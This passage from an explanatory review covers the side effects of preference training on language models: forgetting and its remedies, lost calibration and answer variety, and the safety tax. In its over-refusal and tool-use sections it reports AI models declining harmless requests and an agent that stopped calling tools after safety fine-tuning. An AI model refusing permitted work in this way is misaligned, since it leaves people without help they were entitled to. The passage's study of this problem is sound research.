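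$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top} g)$$

In the two-parameter example, the projection turns $(-0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0, 0.8)$. The same step now leaves the older loss unchanged and lowers the preference loss by 0.064 instead of 0.10, about a third less. The projection removes movement that would have helped the older tasks as well as movement that would have hurt them.

The guarantee holds only for small steps and only for abilities that the reference data covers. The protected directions also shift as the model changes, so Sun and colleagues recompute them at intervals, which increases the compute needed for training.

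After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, projection raised the average performance gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These averages combine tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so they could rise even if safety fell. They also don't measure how much of its original ability each model kept.

### Choosing pairs that do less damage

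The remedies so far change the training and keep the data. Kim and colleagues do the reverse with BALIGN, which selects a small share of the preference pairs for ordinary DPO. It scores each pair on three features:

1. The reference margin is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the preferred answer, minus the same figure for the rejected one. Large margins in either direction count as risky.
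2. The length difference is the gap between the two answers in tokens.
3. Similarity measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with general test data.

Training on a pair with a large negative margin has to reverse a strong tendency in the model, while a pair with a large positive margin adds little because the model already favours the right answer. DPO still trains on the second kind just as strongly at first, because its loss measures change from the starting model, which is initially zero for every pair. For Llama, Kim and colleagues weight positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones. Length matters because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a much longer answer can dominate the update regardless of its quality.

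To check these ideas, they sorted Anthropic's comparisons into fifths by each feature and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each fifth separately. Average ability fell by 0.08 points after training on the fifth with the least risky margins and by 3.48 points after training on the fifth with the riskiest. When the comparisons were sorted by length, the drop ranged from 0.38 to 2.19 points, with a less regular pattern. Similarity made little difference to forgetting, but the model learned preferences less than half as well from the most similar fifth as from the least similar one.

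The next table shows results for all the data, a random 5% and the 5% that BALIGN chose. Forgetting is the drop in average score across five benchmarks. Gain is the rise in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and data | Forgetting: all / random / BALIGN | Gain: all / random / BALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 2.09 / 0.86 | 3.76 / 3.16 / 4.61 |
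| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 1.08 / 0.93 | 8.67 / 7.00 / 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 1.13 / 0.38 | 3.33 / 1.92 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 0.70 / 0.13 | 8.06 / 3.46 / 8.37 |

Much of the protection comes from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs, about 2,200, prevented between half and four-fifths of the forgetting. For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN's careful selection prevented only another 0.15 points of loss, about as much as one problem on the HumanEval programming test adds to the average. BALIGN's clearer advantage is that it kept the full gain from training, while random selection usually lost some of it.

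It is unclear whether that gain means better answers. After BALIGN, Llama ranked the harmless answer higher only 56% of the time, and Rafailov and colleagues had found almost no relation between this kind of accuracy and the quality of what a DPO model writes. A study in which people compared the models' answers would settle whether BALIGN sacrifices any alignment.

### Learning from the model's own answers

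Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models under different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new skill and older abilities. Older abilities stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning as the new skill improved, but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics.

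Many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where it started. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Training it only on its own correct samples moves it towards 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. Training it to imitate a teacher who always writes B leads to a divergence of 2.30, and the result is no more accurate than the 80/20 policy.

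Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models it explained 71%. They also used supervised training to fit the classifier to labels constructed to solve the task with the least possible divergence. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the target that the model moved towards.

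Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points under supervised fine-tuning and didn't fall at all under reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than generating them at every step.

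The link with KL divergence is less secure, since Chen and colleagues found that it didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its earlier ability after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even though reinforcement learning had moved its outputs further from the original model's.

Joshi and colleagues challenge this comparison. When they reran the Llama experiment with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, gentler settings lowered the new task's score by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on old tasks by 9.27 points. Developers who choose settings by the new task's score alone would therefore pick the more damaging ones. Chen and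 colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model couldn't reach the same target score. The smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give a model more updates in the same number of passes through the data.

Training on the model's own answers kept an advantage on one task, American bar exam questions. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of it that has seen the correct solution guides each token. When they allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. The choice of teacher may also affect forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot far more than a Qwen model when both imitated a larger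 Qwen model. The larger model's answers were presumably more like the smaller Qwen's own.

None of these experiments used a reward learned from human preferences, and their results don't transfer easily to training that does. InstructGPT's policy learned from its own samples and still lost ability under RLHF alone. The OpenLLaMA model that Lin and colleagues trained also learned from its own samples, by imitating the best ones, and it forgot more as its reward rose. One possible reason is that a reward for correct answers stops changing the policy once its answers are correct, while a reward model can nearly always score some other answer higher, so the policy keeps changing. DPO on a fixed dataset may not forget less than supervised fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a related method that learns from fixed pairs, it forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

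### What small models leave open

Apart from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for frontier models. A larger network might have room to learn new behaviour with less interference with old abilities, as Anthropic's 2022 results suggested. In InstructGPT, however, the losses from RLHF alone grew with model size. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to support strong conclusions about models many times larger.

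Frontier developers also train differently from most of these experiments, which add one short stage to a finished assistant. They run many stages, with far more reinforcement learning, and can restore a lost ability in a later one. They also have their own pretraining data, so they can replay text that outside researchers can't get. The remedy that works best on 7-billion-parameter models might therefore be unnecessary in frontier training, or too weak for it.

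Projection and BALIGN also rely on a sample of the abilities that a developer wants to keep, and a frontier model has many that no benchmark covers. Joshi and colleagues found some evidence that a sample may be enough. Losses of ability on their nine kinds of test mostly rose and fell together, and checking only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led them to the same training settings as checking all nine. However, this evidence covers only abilities they had tests for. They also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't need a test, but neither the training loss nor how far the parameters had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

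## Costs that accuracy benchmarks do not show

An accuracy benchmark usually records only whether a model's answer to each question is right. A model can keep the same score after preference training while assigning higher confidence to its wrong answers, giving less varied answers or refusing harmless requests. Question-and-answer tests can also miss a decline in the model's ability to complete long tasks that require tools.

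### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers ten questions and gives each answer a probability of 70%. If seven answers are right, it is calibrated. Now suppose further training raises that probability to 95% on all ten questions without changing any answer. Accuracy is still 70%, but a user who checks only answers with less than 90% confidence would have checked all ten before this training and would now leave the three wrong ones unchecked.

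Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts $n$ answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.25.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known measurement of a loss in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

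There is good reason to expect rewards to cause overconfidence. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time, and a model gives it probability $q$. Next-token training minimises $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A reward of 1 for a right answer averages $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The KL penalty limits the push towards $q = 1$ but doesn't remove it. In the earlier calculation, a 60–40 split among annotators became near-certainty despite the penalty.

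Raising the sampling temperature can correct a model's average confidence, but a single temperature can't restore distinctions that training has erased. In the example, a temperature of about 3.5 turns the 95% back into 70% and leaves every answer unchanged. But if the original model had given 90% confidence on five easy questions and 50% on five hard ones, the corrected model would give 70% on all ten. Its average would be right, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check.

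Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested this by sampling ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were worded similarly enough to count as one. Agreement is the same on all of these questions, so it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

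The probabilities of individual tokens still helped a little on those questions. Certainty estimated from them was lower for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They worked better on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, where accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when the model answered only the half for which its estimated certainty was highest. Some information about uncertainty therefore remains after training, though how much depends on the task.

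Liu cites a 2024 study in which instruction tuning improved the confidence that models state in words, and doesn't claim that alignment harms every kind of confidence. The experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how well calibrated frontier models are.

### Variety in answers

A model that gives the same response ten times does no harm on a factual question if the response is correct, but it is little use to someone looking for slogan ideas. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, and this finding has held up in newer small models. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) generated ten summaries of each Reddit post and measured the share of distinct word sequences in them.

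| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is good evidence that the RLHF stage caused the loss. The loss varied by task, and on general instructions Gemma 2B fell only from 0.186 to 0.169.

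The curiosity bonus recovered some of the variety lost in ordinary RLHF. A small network predicts the model's next internal state, and the model earns extra reward when the prediction is poor, unless the model chose the most probable token. The bonus shrinks as the model repeats a choice. Scores from the reward model stayed about the same or rose slightly, so in these experiments ordinary RLHF had reduced variety more than necessary.

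Liu found that the loss of variety depends heavily on the training recipe. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the share of TruthfulQA questions with ten matching answers was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, it was 0.5% after all its training. The largest increase was in Qwen3-14B, from 1.0% in the base version to 28.5% in the finished version, but that comparison covers every stage of Qwen's post-training. Base models also tend to give off-topic answers, which this measure would count as variety.

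#### Do different models give the same answers?

Using several models wouldn't restore variety if they all gave similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers said that time is a river.

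Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues give a reference value of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they caution that it only shows the scale, and most of those pairs respond to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

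The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The models may not be the cause, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Telling the model in the prompt that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety in the embeddings. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, and the experiment didn't establish whether the metaphors were any good. Prompting can therefore change the wording, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is weak.

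Neither study isolates the effect of preference learning. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why models are similar, and suggest shared training data or training on text that other models wrote as possible causes.

#### Variety among good answers

A base model can produce varied answers because many of them are nonsense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only distinct answers that meet a quality standard:

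$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid answers}}{\text{number of answers sampled}}$$

Suppose a base model and a preference-trained model each write 32 programs. Of the base model's programs, 8 run and all 8 do different things. Of the preference-trained model's, 28 run, but half of those are duplicates, which leaves 14 distinct programs. Effective diversity, the share of all programs written that run and are distinct, is 25% for the base model and 44% for the preference-trained model, even though the latter's working programs are less varied.

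In tests on 108 open-ended programming tasks with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs than base or supervised models, although more of their working programs were duplicates. The advantage over supervised models was clear for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO. A program counted as working if it ran and returned something for every test input. This is a low standard, but it avoids relying on another model's judgment.

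They report the same pattern in creative writing, where an AI judge scored stories for both quality and similarity, and the measure multiplied quality by difference. Better stories could therefore raise the score even if they were more alike. By the judge's difference scores alone, preference-trained models were much less varied. Someone who wants several usable drafts may still be better off with the preference-trained model, but the finding doesn't show that its good drafts differ more from one another.

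#### Why variety matters over many attempts

When a program can check answers, a developer can sample many and keep one that works. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on each independent attempt. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its single-attempt score rises from 30% to 60%, but its expected score with ten attempts falls from 97% to 60%.

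*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) cites several studies in which post-trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts at each problem, for example 512. It also tracks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models at first solved new problems faster in training than repeated sampling from the starting model did, but they eventually fell behind. They also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had never solved. Those problems had produced no reward to learn from, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

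That experiment rewarded correct answers and involved no human preferences. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) also used checkable rewards in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* and found that wording, logic and meaning all became less varied over 200 steps. Loss of variety is therefore a risk of reinforcement learning in general. Song and colleagues reduced this loss by rewarding answers the model had rarely given or by penalising repeats within a batch, and accuracy also improved.

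### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A nurse who asks what dose of a sedative would be fatal may want to avoid giving it. If a model refuses, she doesn't get an answer, but a benchmark of exam questions may not include any requests like hers.

XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound sensitive. For OR-Bench, a language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies those labels to both benchmarks and counts both kinds of refusal as failures. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) instead reports the share of XSTest prompts that receive appropriate answers, so higher scores are better.

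Older tests of this kind are close to saturated for current models, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), but some models still fail to answer prompts in the harder part of OR-Bench. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of these prompts, but the model itself wrote a refusal to only 6.2%. A separate classifier blocked the other 17.4% before they reached the model. Preference training can't have caused those blocks, and Anthropic could remove them without retraining the model.

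Refusal rates can be much higher in biological research. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts from this field in several tiers of risk. On the benign tier, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures come from only 12 prompts with five trials each, so they are weak evidence about biology questions in general. Across all tiers, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Such low rates aren't necessarily better, because they mean the models also answer the riskier prompts.

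Over-refusal is easier to justify where a single harmful answer could be disastrous. Suppose 10 of 100,000 biology requests are dangerous, and a safeguard stops 9 of them while wrongly refusing 2% of the rest. About 2,000 people with harmless requests go without an answer. That may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would not be to prevent rude jokes. Even when it is justified, those 2,000 people are worse off, and they may not be the ones who benefit from the safeguard.

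Nor does preference learning have to produce much over-refusal, since PPO and DPO rarely refused harmless requests in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues.

### Reasoning and tool use

Safety training can also damage abilities unrelated to refusing. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored the safety but lowered its reasoning ability. Of their two safety datasets, the one that produced the safer model also reduced reasoning ability more, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

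The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, but two datasets can't show that the loss is inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax by the same before-and-after comparison used for the alignment tax, so the loss can be zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the loss. In earlier work, safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. Another method freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

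The loss can be larger when a model has to act. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for one pass on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples that each show either a refusal of a harmful task or proper tool use on a harmless one.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Safe conduct when a user asks for harmful actions | 44.1% | 91.4% |
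| AgentHarm | Safe conduct on explicitly harmful tasks | 60.8% | 100% |
| BFCL Multi-Turn | Tool tasks that take several steps | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| API-Bank | Correct tool calls | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The trained model had largely stopped calling tools. This also makes the safety gains less impressive, because an agent that takes no actions will pass almost any test of whether it avoids harm.

AgentAlign reported very little loss of usefulness, but it measured this on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm. BFCL is stricter because it checks whether the model's actions left a simulated environment in the correct final state. A developer who relied on AgentHarm could have released an agent that fails five out of six multi-step jobs.

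Some of the safety gain was possible without fine-tuning. When the original Qwen3-4B first completed 20 ordinary tool tasks in the same conversation, its SODA score rose from 44.1% to 72.5%. It lost little or no ability, scoring 65.5% on BFCL and 82.4% on API-Bank. It was still less safe than the fine-tuned model, but far more useful.

The reasoning study and the tool-calling study both tested safety training by imitation, not RLHF. RLHF trains a model on its own answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues found often causes less forgetting, so it might do less damage on the same requests. But it could do more damage if a reward model scored every refusal highly and the policy learned to refuse whenever it could.

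### Costs of the method and costs of the developer's rules

Overconfidence and lost variety can arise whenever training rewards the best answer but not calibrated probabilities or alternative answers. A developer with completely different values would face the same risk, and would need a different training objective or a correction after training to reduce it.

Refusals depend much more on what the developer wants. If Anthropic's rules forbid a class of biology questions, a better training algorithm would only make the model refuse them more reliably. But if the rules allow the nurse's question about a fatal dose and the model still refuses, the error is in the training or the classifier. An over-refusal score can't separate these cases unless someone compares each refusal with the developer's rules.

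Qwen3-4B's failure with tools came from the training method, since AgentAlign's data includes examples of proper tool use. But that method was imitation, not RLHF. To find out how much RLHF would reduce the same ability, researchers could start from the same Qwen3-4B, train one copy to imitate good responses and another on comparisons of responses to the same requests, and stop both at the same level of safety. Any difference in their BFCL scores would then come from how they learned the rules, because the rules would be the same.
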